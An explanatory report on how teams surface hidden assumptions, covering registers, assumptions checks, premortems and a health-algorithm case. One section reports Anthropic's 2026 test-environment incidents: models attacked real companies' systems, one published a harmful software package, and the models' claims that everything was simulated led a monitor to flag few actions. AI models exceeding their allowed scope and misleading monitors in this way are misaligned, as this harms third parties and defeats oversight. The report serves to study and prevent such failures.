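# How AI developers find the hidden assumptions in their systems, and how auditors check that they looked

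## What hidden assumptions are and why development teams miss them

The people who build an AI system take many things for granted: that its training records mean what they appear to mean, that users will interpret its output sensibly, and that tests resemble the conditions the system will meet later. Most of these assumptions are true or harmless, and no team could list them all. But the whole design depends on a few of them, and if one of those is false, the system can fail in a way that nobody thought to test for. Military planners, and later security specialists and AI developers, worked out exercises for finding such assumptions early. Anyone who relies on a developer's claim to have done these exercises also needs a way to check it, which is an auditor's job.

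An assumption is anything that a plan, design or argument treats as true. A hidden assumption is one that a design, test or safety argument needs to be true but that nobody has stated or checked. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would change the decision that rests on it. Dewar uses this building metaphor in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a book on a method first used by American military planners. He and his co-authors had earlier called such assumptions "important". According to a summary of the method on the Substack The Lateral Lens, they tested an assumption by supposing the opposite and seeing whether the plan would change significantly. Dewar gives the example of someone who chooses a seafood restaurant for a special guest without asking whether the guest eats seafood. The evening depends on the assumption that the guest does, which might well be false but could be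 checked with one question.

Assumptions, risks and requirements are easy to confuse because they often concern the same thing. Take a closed network for testing AI models. "The network has no internet connection" is an assumption. "The network must have no internet connection" is a requirement, which the network's builder may or may not have met. "A model might get into a stranger's computer" is a risk, a possible harm whose likelihood can be estimated. A false assumption can cause a team to overlook a risk, since a team that is sure the network is sealed has no reason to estimate what would happen if it were open. A requirement becomes an assumption when people believe it has been met because someone wrote it down.

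### Where assumptions enter an AI system

Developers make assumptions when they choose the problem, the data and the measure of success, when they decide who will use the system and where, and when they set the test conditions and safeguards. One medical case involves several of these assumptions.

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing time and appointments. The programmes are expensive, so they use software to pick the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one widely used algorithm with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted what each patient would cost in the coming year, and that cost was used as a measure of how much care the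 patient needed.

As a measure of success, cost looks reasonable, because sicker people generally cost more. It also passed an obvious test for bias. Calibration across two groups means that patients with the same score R have, on average, the same outcome Y whichever group they belong to:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The equation roughly held when Y was cost. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But it failed when Y was illness, because Black patients at the score that triggered automatic entry to the programme had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending was bound to be a biased forecast of need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing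 the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The cost measure would have passed a conventional validity check, as *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out, because comparing predicted cost with actual cost cannot reveal that cost is the wrong thing to predict.

The choice of problem also rested on an assumption. The health systems wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, but benefit is hard to estimate, so they assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. Doctors reviewed many of the high-scoring patients before enrolment, but they did little to correct the scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of scores and 26.9 per cent in one that took the patients with the worst predicted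 health in each band. The study covers one algorithm at one hospital, though using cost as the target was standard across the industry.

Teams can make hidden assumptions about their data. For example, a pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that the device's accuracy varies across racial groups because of differences in skin. A team that trains a model on hospital records containing these readings assumes, usually without thinking about it, that the same number means the same thing for every patient.

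The setting in which a system is used can also change while the system stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, found that its staff's use of autonomous agents had outgrown its access controls and monitoring.

Safeguards also rest on assumptions. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions, on the assumption that the reasoning will help reveal harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a harmful transcript from a test whose conditions everyone involved had misunderstood. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions in that transcript. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor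 flagged about 50 per cent of the actions.

### The Anthropic test-environment incidents

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well the model can break into computers, to decide what protections it needs. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and must retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The model runs without the public version's cyber safeguards, because the aim is to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the exercise is properly contained. An outside partner, Irregular, built the exercises. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

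In seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours, four models entered real organisations' systems. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target. It acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise anyway. Claude Mythos 5 placed a harmful package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to reach a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system and stopped once it concluded that the system was real, but it carried on in most reruns from similar points, so the stop may have been luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found its target unreachable, tried and failed to abort the task, and then entered third parties' systems.

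The earliest of these runs dates from January 2026, and neither company noticed anything until late July. The search was prompted when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs two days later and had found three incidents by the following day. The fourth turned up in August, in a batch of transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

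| What people took for granted | Who held it | What would have shown it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| The test machines had no route to the internet | Anthropic and Irregular | Testing every network path before the evaluation, or reading the network logs |
| The exercise had a solution inside the test environment | Anthropic and Irregular | Confirming beforehand that the target was online and the task solvable |
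| The fictional company's name would lead nowhere real | Irregular, which chose it | Looking the name up |
| A model would stay within the exercise although no prompt listed the systems in scope | Anthropic | A supervised trial run in which the model looks for a way out |
| Pre-release audits would reveal recklessness this severe | Anthropic | An exercise with mixed signs of realism and no solution in scope, which Anthropic had never run |

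The first and last rows follow Anthropic's account closely. The middle three are partly inferred from what went wrong and from the rules the company has since asked its testers to follow.

The assumption in the first row is load-bearing in the strict sense, since the decision to run the models without safeguards depended on it. In its August follow-up, Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The assumption still counts as hidden even though it was written in the prompts as a fact, because telling a model that a network is sealed does not establish that it is. Anthropic now wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to word limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that assume the isolation works ("You do not have internet access").

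The first investigation also had a weak premise. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, largely because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation. By September the company thought it had been wrong to infer so much from what the models wrote. Other instances of Mythos 5, shown outputs from the incident one at a time and without the earlier context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Making it clearer that the environment was real barely changed the model's behaviour until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, but still maintains that proper isolation would have prevented them. Isolation would also have left the recklessness undiscovered. This is Anthropic's account of its own failure,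 and the company has already revised it once. It has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, for a separate investigation.

### Why teams overlook them

None of the checks in the table is difficult. Looking up a company name, for example, takes a minute. So teams must skip these checks mostly because something makes people feel that a check is unnecessary, or that it isn't their place to ask for one.

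Development teams miss hidden assumptions largely because their members share a background. People with the same training and employer tend to take the same things for granted, so nobody has a reason to mention them. Dewar describes how the premises of a successful plan become part of an organisation's standard procedures and culture until its members forget them or come to regard them as beyond challenge. Comparing a system with its competitors may not expose these assumptions. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used health-risk algorithms, it too judged accuracy by how well they predicted cost. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have seen how unequal access to care would affect cost, while clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. This is conjecture,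 but it fits the way such projects divide their labour.

Putting those people in one room would help less than one might expect, because a discussion is more likely to bring up facts that everyone already knows. Suppose six people attend a meeting, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all six know has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of coming up, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one of them knows. The fact that would overturn an assumption is often one that only one person, such as the network engineer or the ward nurse, has had reason to learn.

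Sunk cost, the money and effort already spent that can't be recovered, also discourages teams from questioning their premises, though that spending should have no bearing on whether a premise is sound. A doubt about the problem itself may take only a conversation to address at the start of a project. At the end, it could mean discarding a year's work, so people who have done that work have every reason to prefer smaller questions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticizes AI companies for mostly testing what they have already built, and argues that they should ask whether a problem needs AI at all before they build anything.

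People may also keep objections to themselves for fear of how colleagues will react. Dewar opens his book with a group of American officers in 1940, one of whom suggests that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air. The others dismiss the idea, and an officer who gets that response may well keep the next idea to himself. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) draws on her experience on a team that challenged plans at US Central Command in 2012 and 2013. She says that planners short of time drift towards whatever seems most plausible and least contentious. Her team questioned the 2013 plans' premises that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that the Assad government in Syria would soon fall. The planners acknowledged the alternatives but struggled to do anything with them. They had no process for writing a contingency plan without an order, no incentive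 to complicate their work and no duty to show the alternatives to decision-makers. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

Gerber's account is one participant's recollection, and it comes from war planning. But it suggests that a team can miss an assumption even after a colleague has pointed it out, because the organisation has no process for dealing with it.

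### Looking for assumptions, and checking that someone looked

Teams can record such remarks in an assumption register, a dated list with an owner and a test for each entry. Five practices help to fill it. In a premortem, a team supposes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. A devil's advocate is a person or program assigned to argue against the favoured plan, whatever they believe. Structured dissent is a set of rules for drawing out sincere disagreement, recording it and requiring someone to answer it. A red team, separate from the builders, attacks the system or the reasoning behind it. In an independent expert review, qualified people with no stake in the result examine the system or its safety argument.

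Auditors need different evidence because they are checking whether the developer did these things. Dated notes, names and follow-up decisions can establish that a team held a premortem in March, but the notes may be genuine and the team may still have missed the one assumption that mattered. Gerber cites a 2024 study by the research institute Data & Society which observed that organisations often take up red teaming "for optics". A developer can also discover a false assumption without using these methods. Anthropic learned in July 2026 that its test machines were online because a competitor's disclosure led it to re-examine its own transcripts, without any help from a premortem or register.

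## Writing assumptions down and ranking them

An assumption register can be a spreadsheet. Each entry records the assumption's owner, its test, the evidence for it, and a sign that would show it has failed. In a register for Anthropic's cyber evaluations, the entry "The test machines have no route to the internet" would have needed a named owner and an explanation of how that person knew this.

A team can build a register in five steps:

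1. State the decision in one sentence, with its date.
2. Ask what must be true for the decision to be right.
3. Write each answer as a sentence that could be false. "Our data is good" is too vague to fail. "At least 95 per cent of the delivery dates in our database match the courier's records" could fail tomorrow.
4. Rate each sentence for how much the decision depends on it and how likely it is to fail.
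5. Give each of the highest-rated assumptions an owner, a test and a warning sign, and write down what the team will do if the sign appears.

The decision comes first because an assumption is load-bearing only in relation to some decision. For example, the assumption that the refund database updates every night may matter a great deal to a team automating refunds and hardly at all to one redesigning the returns page.

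Teams tend to leave whatever they regard as a fact out of the assumptions register. *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) quotes American military doctrine, which separates facts, which are known to be true, from assumptions, which are suppositions. In a 1993 report for the US Army, Dewar and three co-authors deliberately ignored that distinction. They pointed out that a statement such as "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" looks like a fact but rests on indirect measurement. The figure in "The model is 94 per cent accurate" similarly depends on which examples somebody chose for the test, so the statement belongs on the register if the decision relies on it.

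The five steps borrow from three older methods, which intelligence analysts, management theorists and military planners developed for their own purposes. (Premortems, the subject of the next section, are another source of entries.)

### The key assumptions check

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) presents twelve structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for organising and challenging an analyst's reasoning. The first is the key assumptions check. Analysts write their current conclusion where everyone can see it, then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold. They ask why each premise must be true, whether it would hold under all conditions, and whether it could have been true in the past but be less so now. Finally, they cut the list to the premises the conclusion requires and consider what information would undermine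 those.

An online summary of the technique, *Key Assumptions Check*, applies it to the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington. Investigators first looked for a white man with military training who was acting alone and driving a white van. The check splits this description into five assumptions. It was highly likely, but not certain, that the sniper was male and that he acted alone. There was some risk in ruling out suspects who weren't white, and too little reason to exclude people without military training. A credible eyewitness had reported the van, but the Washington suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet Caprice. Whoever wrote the summary knew how the case ended, so the example can't show that the check would have helped the police at the time.

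The check suits a small team examining a single conclusion, at the start of a project or just before the conclusion becomes final. It also helps when a group has worked on something for so long that its view has become fixed.

Software can list some of the assumptions. According to the same summary, Scott Roberts had the language model GPT-4 look for assumptions in a finished report on North Korean IT workers. It found about 30, of varying quality. Roberts had to give it the report in pieces, so it often missed evidence elsewhere in the document. Newer models can read such a report whole, which should fix that problem. But a document won't contain what the network engineer knows and never wrote down.

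### Strategic assumption surfacing and testing

Richard Mason, Ian Mitroff and Jim Emshoff developed a method that relies more on having different people make separate lists. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing* sets out the procedure. An organiser forms groups of six to eight people who get on well, and makes the groups as different as possible in knowledge and outlook. Each group lists the assumptions it sees in the plan, often starting from a list of everyone with a stake in it.

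Kilmann's *Assumptional Analysis* explains how to use stakeholders in more detail. For each stakeholder, such as a customer, supplier or regulator, the group asks what would have to be true of them for the plan to be right. Members write each answer in the form that best supports the plan, however ridiculous it looks, and check later whether it is true. This order is sensible because people who judge each assumption as they write it will probably leave out the embarrassing ones.

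The group then supposes the opposite of each assumption, as Dewar did, and drops any assumption whose opposite would not significantly change the plan. Members plot the rest by importance and certainty. In Kilmann's version, the certainty scale runs from 50 per cent, where an assumption is as likely to be false as true, to 100 per cent, so an assumption that everyone knows to be false counts as certain.

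| | Fairly certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Important to the decision | Build on it if it is true. If it is plainly false, rewrite it and reconsider the decision | Investigate it before anything else |
| Unimportant to the decision | Drop it | Set it aside, and look again when circumstances change |

Kilmann says groups get their biggest surprises from important assumptions that turn out to be plainly false. People can know that something is false and still follow a plan that depends on it being true.

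When the groups meet, each presents its plot while the others may ask only clarifying questions, and then they debate openly. If the groups can't agree on an assumption, the organiser records what is known about it and who will research it further.

Kilmann describes a nine-hour workshop in which he divided twenty specialists in organisational change into three groups by profession: human resources, organisational development and organisational design. Their lists of stakeholders were about 95 per cent the same, but their assumptions differed. Six of the participants then compared the results and found that each profession assumed the other two had already done their work. Kilmann admits that he has no scientific results to support his claim that the workshop changed how the participants think. Still, it is easy to imagine the same pattern of assumptions in an AI project, where the modelling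 team assumes that the data team has checked the labels, and both assume that somebody in the product team has found out who the users are.

This method suits a decision that several departments must carry out together but that each only partly understands. It takes far more staff time than a key assumptions check, so it makes little sense for a routine change.

### Assumption-based planning

Dewar's method, assumption-based planning, starts from an existing plan. The planners ask what each of the organisation's stated intentions implies about the world. Statements that record a choice reveal the most. In the 1993 report, Dewar and his co-authors contrast an army's promise to stress offensive operations with a promise to produce the highest-quality soldiers. Preferring attack to defence implies a belief about the army's enemies, but the promise about soldiers reveals little because no army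 sets out to produce bad ones. Planners would likewise learn a good deal from "The agent may spend up to $100 without asking" but almost nothing from "We will build a trustworthy agent."

When RAND, the research institute where Dewar worked, applied the method to a draft of the Army's future doctrine, the researchers and the draft's writers agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 stated in the documents and eight implicit. The report prints nine of them as examples, and the researchers judged that only the implicit ones among those nine were arguably important. One was that the Army's long-range weapons would work well enough to matter. This was a single exercise, but it suggests that a register copied from the "Assumptions" page of a design document could miss the important assumptions.

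Planners next look for vulnerable assumptions, meaning those that a plausible event could make fail within the period the plan covers. For the Army exercise, the researchers asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army should now look like. They asked whether the United States was still the world's policeman and whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield. Their questions revealed which changes they thought possible. Dewar and his colleagues wanted people who knew the organisation well to identify its assumptions, but thought outsiders might be better at imagining how those assumptions could fail. A team about to release an AI system could try the exercise on colleagues from another department, asking them to imagine that they had been asleep for one year.

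The planners define up to three things for each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is weakening. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a hedging action prepares the organisation in case it fails. In Dewar's example, someone has an unreliable car on the night of an important dinner. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and joining a motoring club that rescues stranded drivers is a hedging action.

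Good signposts are hard to find, because they have to be unambiguous and preferably difficult to fake. The 1993 report retells a case from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a large platform for the Troll gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay up. Prices would fall if European governments dropped an informal agreement that limited the Soviet share of their markets to 35 per cent, which they would do only if relations with the Soviet Union improved. Shell's planners therefore listed Soviet politicians and economists who might lead a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev.

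Assumption-based planning suits a plan that will run for a long time in unsettled conditions. Dewar says it is unlikely to uncover much in a fairly stable world. It also works best on a mature plan, because an early sketch doesn't contain the trade-offs that reveal its assumptions. An AI product meets both criteria if it already has a design and its underlying model and users will change several times a year.

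### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop receives 400 refund requests a day and wants an AI agent to handle them. From 1 March, the agent may pay refunds of up to $100 on its own and refuse requests that fall outside the shop's policy. It flags doubtful requests and larger ones for an employee, who has three hours a day to review them.

The team lists seven assumptions, rates the importance of each from 1 to 5, and estimates the chance that it will fail within six months. Multiplying the two numbers gives a rough measure of risk. Dewar and his co-authors proposed a similar method for shortening a long list of assumptions.

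| Assumption | Importance | Chance of failing | Product | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing a customer writes can make the agent break the refund policy | 5 | 40% | 2.0 | Send it messages with false claims and concealed instructions |
| One employee can review all flagged requests in three hours a day | 4 | 40% | 1.6 | Run the agent on requests from the busiest month |
| Customers who are wrongly refused will complain | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | Have a person recheck 50 random refusals a week |
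| Past decisions by staff, which the team used to test the agent, followed the policy | 4 | 30% | 1.2 | Have a manager decide 100 old cases again without seeing the outcome |
| The order database shows every refund within a minute | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | Pay a refund and ask for it again at once |
| Customers want an answer within minutes | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | Ask them |
| The bank can reverse a mistaken refund within a day | 3 | 10% | 0.3 | Reverse a payment of one dollar |

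The assumption about complaints is the easiest to overlook. The shop plans to count complaints to find out how often the agent wrongly refuses people, but the count will miss customers who shop elsewhere without complaining. The hospital algorithm in the previous section had the same flaw because it used the cost of care to represent the need for it.

The table also shows a weakness in multiplying. The assumptions about the order database and the customers' impatience tie at 0.5, although a slow database could lead the shop to pay thousands of refunds twice. The shop would introduce the agent even if customers were happy to wait until Thursday, so the team should have removed the assumption about impatience before scoring anything. The percentages are also guesses, meant to help the team decide what to test first, so arguing over whether a chance is 30 or 35 per cent wastes time.

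The full entry for the employee's workload might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | One employee can review all flagged requests in three hours a day |
| Date and owner | 10 February; the head of customer service, by name |
| Evidence | In a two-week trial the agent flagged 5 per cent of requests, and each review took six minutes |
| Test | Run the agent on January's requests, when customers return Christmas presents |
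| Warning sign | Reviews take more than two and a half hours on three days running |
| Shaping action | Write clearer rules for late deliveries, the most common reason for a flag |
| Hedging action | Train a second reviewer who can step in at a day's notice |

The arithmetic is simple:

hours of review = requests × share flagged × minutes per review ÷ 60

If the agent flags 5 per cent of 400 requests and each flagged case takes six minutes, the employee has 20 cases and two hours of work. If it flags 20 per cent, there are 80 cases and eight hours of work. The work fills the three hours at 7.5 per cent, and the assumption fails above that. A courier strike or a slightly more cautious version of the model could push the share past that point, even though the agent might be doing what its designers intended.

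At 20 per cent, an employee who spends six minutes on each case will finish 30 a day, and the backlog will grow by 50 a day. If the employee feels obliged to clear the queue, each case will get only two and a quarter minutes. Rushing is more dangerous than a backlog, because the shop's records would still show that a person had reviewed every flagged request.

When the shop added human review to guard against the agent's mistakes, it also took on a new assumption about staff time. Dewar warns that this is common, because a plan for dealing with one threat can bring uncertainties that nobody looked for when first studying the problem. So each time the team adds a safeguard, it should return to the second step and ask what must be true for the safeguard to work.

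### Do these techniques work?

Most of the evidence comes from intelligence agencies, and it covers whether analysts use structured techniques more than whether the techniques make them right more often. In a pilot review for RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) read 29 long CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014. Six explicitly used a structured technique, and only one of those was built around an assumptions check. Across these and two further samples, from the CIA and other parts of the intelligence community, 18 of 63 papers explicitly used a structured technique.

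The assumptions-check paper set out the evidence for and against four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. It also noted gaps in the information, dissenting views and what would follow if an assumption were wrong. Artner and colleagues thought the paper was effective, though better suited to specialists than to a senior official who wants a single answer. They also found that, in general, papers using structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes. The CIA papers that didn't use them tended to predict that current conditions would continue, without stating the assumptions behind that prediction.

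This is weak evidence that the techniques caused the difference. The reviewers used their own judgment of quality and could see which papers had used the techniques. All of those papers dealt mainly with open questions about the future, where any good analyst might discuss several outcomes. The review did not examine accuracy. Interviews for the same project suggested that none of the agencies routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or what difference they made.

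Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency for *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, and one in three said they never used the techniques, although a 2004 law had made them mandatory. Analysts with training were more likely to use them (p = 0.001, with a Cramér's V of 0.41 on a scale of association from 0 to 1). Those who thought the techniques valuable were also more likely to use them, but the association was weaker (p = 0.049, V = 0.23). Time pressure showed no significant relation to use (p = 0.74), which is surprising because almost all the people Artner and colleagues interviewed reported that many analysts found the techniques too slow. A survey of 80 people could miss a modest effect of time pressure, but an organisation whose staff say they are too busy to keep a register might try training them before it concludes that lack of time is the reason.

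Coulthart also reviewed published research on twelve core techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for three: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare several explanations against the same evidence. The key assumptions check was not among them. He also found that face-to-face collaboration made people less creative, and a small experiment with 21 graduate students had a similar result. This is a good reason for everyone building a register to write their own list before the team meets.

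Cognitive scientists have since argued that no evidence shows structured techniques reduce bias, and that some may add new biases. For example, a team that has learned to distrust its premises might begin to doubt the sound ones. Experiments give the critics some support. A 2004 study that Artner and colleagues cite found that analysing competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, only among people with no professional background in intelligence.

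Defenders answer that most experiments have tested people working alone, whereas analysts are meant to use the techniques in groups. This is a fair objection to the experiments, but it isn't evidence that the techniques work. The intelligence specialists Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson argue that a technique designed to counter a known error has "face validity" if it appears to succeed, which is a very low standard. Practitioners argue more convincingly that the techniques supplement expertise and let others see the reasoning. An engineer who writes "The bank can reverse a refund within a day" may be no less biased afterwards, but a colleague in finance can read the sentence and say that it is wrong.

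Dewar and his co-authors acknowledged in 1993 that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works, and proposed to judge theirs by whether planners found it useful. Planners could find a method useful even if it had no effect, so their approval is weak evidence that it works. In his later book, Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers at least one or two load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions that nobody had stated. At one manufacturer in late 2000, every plan appeared to assume continued economic growth, and the head of planning seemed taken aback to hear it. The market fell before the company had fully considered what to do.

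### How registers fail

Some registers contain only safe assumptions. "Customers will continue to request refunds" is true and easy to defend, and no one's project depends on examining it. Kilmann observes that groups often neglect the assumptions that are both important and uncertain, and sometimes deliberately repress them, because people arguing for a plan don't want to reveal its weakest points. Dewar and his co-authors likewise distinguish assumptions that planners haven't noticed from those they suppress, such as the Army's assumption that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years. An AI company might similarly suppress the assumption that its product should exist.

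No form can prevent this. The third edition of the British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* includes a set of questions for self-criticism and warns that the technique is only as good as the honesty of the people using it. One of its questions is still worth adding to any register: which assumptions did the team make to fill a gap in its information? Such assumptions are likely to be uncertain, since the team made them without knowing the answer.

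Showing the list to people who didn't write it also helps. Dewar suggests telling them that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which invites a newcomer to name any obvious one that is missing. He and his co-authors also thought that planners shouldn't shorten the list on their own. Two thousand assumptions are clearly too many, they wrote, but an entry that looks far-fetched may be the one that matters, so the organisation's leaders should help decide whether to remove it. A reader can be suspicious of a register in which every entry is rated "certain".

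Other registers start well, but nobody opens them again. Artner and colleagues found something similar in papers from the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole American intelligence community. Many of these papers list their key assumptions near the beginning but offer no alternative hypotheses, and the list makes no visible difference to the rest of the paper. The equivalent in a development team is a register that someone fills in for a launch review and nobody cites when making later decisions.

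Reviewing the register every three months helps, but an AI system can change between reviews, so the team should also reopen the register when it installs a new model, admits a new group of users or gives the system more authority. If the refund shop raises the agent's limit from $100 to $500, customers can gain up to five times as much from a deceptive message, and the bank's ability to reverse a payment matters more. At each review, the team should write a dated note of what changed, which an auditor can also examine.

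An assumption can also lose its owner. If the head of customer service takes another job, the daily review times may keep arriving in an inbox that no one reads, so the team needs to reassign that person's entries before they leave.

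## Premortems and other exercises in imagining failure

A team can put an assumption on its register only if somebody thinks of it. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) suggest that developers often fail to foresee harm because they can't picture it. They borrow the term "failure of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for forecasts too simple to match what later happened.

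In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, told researchers to describe how others might misuse their work and what would happen if it failed. Boyarskaya and colleagues read the statements in 35 papers. Some researchers wrote that their work was academic and therefore posed no foreseeable risk. Others assumed that wider use of a technique was a benefit, or that only malicious users and careless engineers could cause harm. Some also overlooked the people most vulnerable to harm, who may not build or use the system. Boyarskaya and colleagues reviewed only papers that were already online before a deadline and didn't count how often each attitude appeared, so their review is more useful for identifying blind spots than for estimating how common they are.

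One of its examples is sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. Developers first built them to assess product reviews, but other people later used them to predict suicidal intent. A checklist written for product reviews would probably not have covered that use. Boyarskaya and colleagues doubt that checklists are enough, because a general list misses what is specific to each system and reflects the unstated norms of whoever wrote it. It may even narrow the range of harms that developers consider.

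Several exercises are meant to widen that range. The best known, the premortem, changes the question a team asks about its plan. Others give the team an outside prompt, such as a word, a role or a story.

### How to run a premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem because people who have doubts about a plan are often reluctant to voice them. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), he has the leader announce that the project has already failed and ask what went wrong, whereas in an ordinary review the leader asks what might go wrong. The National Weather Service's handout *The Pre-Mortem*, based on Klein's earlier book, adds timings and allows about an hour for the meeting.

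1. The leader briefs the team on the plan. People who don't know the plan can offer only generic worries, such as "We ran out of money", which would apply to any project.
2. The leader declares that the plan has failed spectacularly. In the version from Klein's book, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball that shows the disaster but is too cheap to show its cause. Nobody needs to argue about whether the plan will fail, so the team can spend its time on why.
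3. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure, alone and in silence, for about three minutes. Klein especially wants the reasons that people would normally leave out as impolitic. Writing first also means that a junior engineer has committed to an answer before hearing what the director thinks.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they go round until every list is empty. A facilitator records the reasons where everyone can see them. Taking turns prevents one talkative person from using up the hour, and a manager who begins by naming a flaw makes it easier for everyone else to do so.
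5. The team revises the plan. The handout recommends dealing with the two or three most worrying items straight away and arranging another meeting for the rest. The team then rereads the list every three or four months, to stay alert to problems that may be starting.

The third and fourth steps also bring out facts that only one person knows, as long as that person writes them down.

Klein describes a premortem on software for planning military air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another organisation, a senior executive attributed the imagined failure to a lack of time to prepare a business case. Nobody had mentioned a time limit in the 90-minute kickoff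 meeting, although a corporate review was approaching. Klein invented the method and had many sessions to choose from, so these examples may be unusually favourable.

A premortem produces causes of failure, but a register lists assumptions, so someone has to turn each cause into an assumption. The simplest way is to ask what would have to be true for the failure not to happen. "The software was too slow in the field" becomes "The algorithm finishes within ten minutes on the oldest laptop that planners use", which a team can test in an afternoon. Some causes will lead to assumptions already on the register. Others will lead to assumptions that few people would volunteer when filling in a register. One such cause, from another of Klein's sessions, was "The chief executive retired and everyone lost interest".

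The leader also has to decide how specific the imagined failure should be. "The product failed" lets people suggest any cause, including the product's price. "The model attacked a real company during a test" is narrower, but the team has to explain how the model reached the company. If Anthropic's testers had imagined that failure in January 2026 and tried to explain it, somebody would probably have brought up the network connection. That is easy to say in hindsight, and a team can't run a separate premortem for every disaster it can think of.

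### A premortem on a software project

*Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, 2022) describes a project to design a tablet that libraries would lend to people with almost no computer experience. The tablet would connect each borrower to a human tutor by video. The software developers and the human factors specialists had been worrying about different things, so all six team members held two premortems in a row. They divided the project by stage, with one premortem about the tutoring session and the other about borrowing and returning the tablet.

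The participants wrote for two minutes before each round of sharing. When someone read out a failure, the others raised their hands if they had written it too. They then grouped the failures, wrote possible solutions for two more minutes, and shared those in the same way. The two premortems took about an hour and a half in total and produced 30 failures and 33 solutions. The team judged that 15 of the solutions were new to everyone.

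Some of the failures were mundane, such as a lost charger, but others exposed the team's assumptions. The team had worked only with librarians who were enthusiasts from an existing tutoring programme, so the design relied on every librarian being confident and keen. A less confident librarian might make the tablet sound difficult or explain it wrongly. The team decided to write instructions for librarians and add a demonstration mode. It also realised that a borrower might not know how to plug the tablet in.

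No second team designed the same tablet without a premortem, so the case can't show that an ordinary meeting would have missed these points. The team also judged for itself which ideas were new. The case does illustrate the kind of assumption a premortem can uncover. Nobody had written "All librarians are enthusiastic" in a design document, and most people would have called it false if asked.

### What the experiments found

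Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature on premortems thin. Klein's article cites one experiment, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in 1989, and misreports it. He writes that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". According to Collins, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The experimenters did not assess the quality of those reasons, so someone who gave 13 reasons instead of ten would score 30 per cent higher even if the extra three were implausible.

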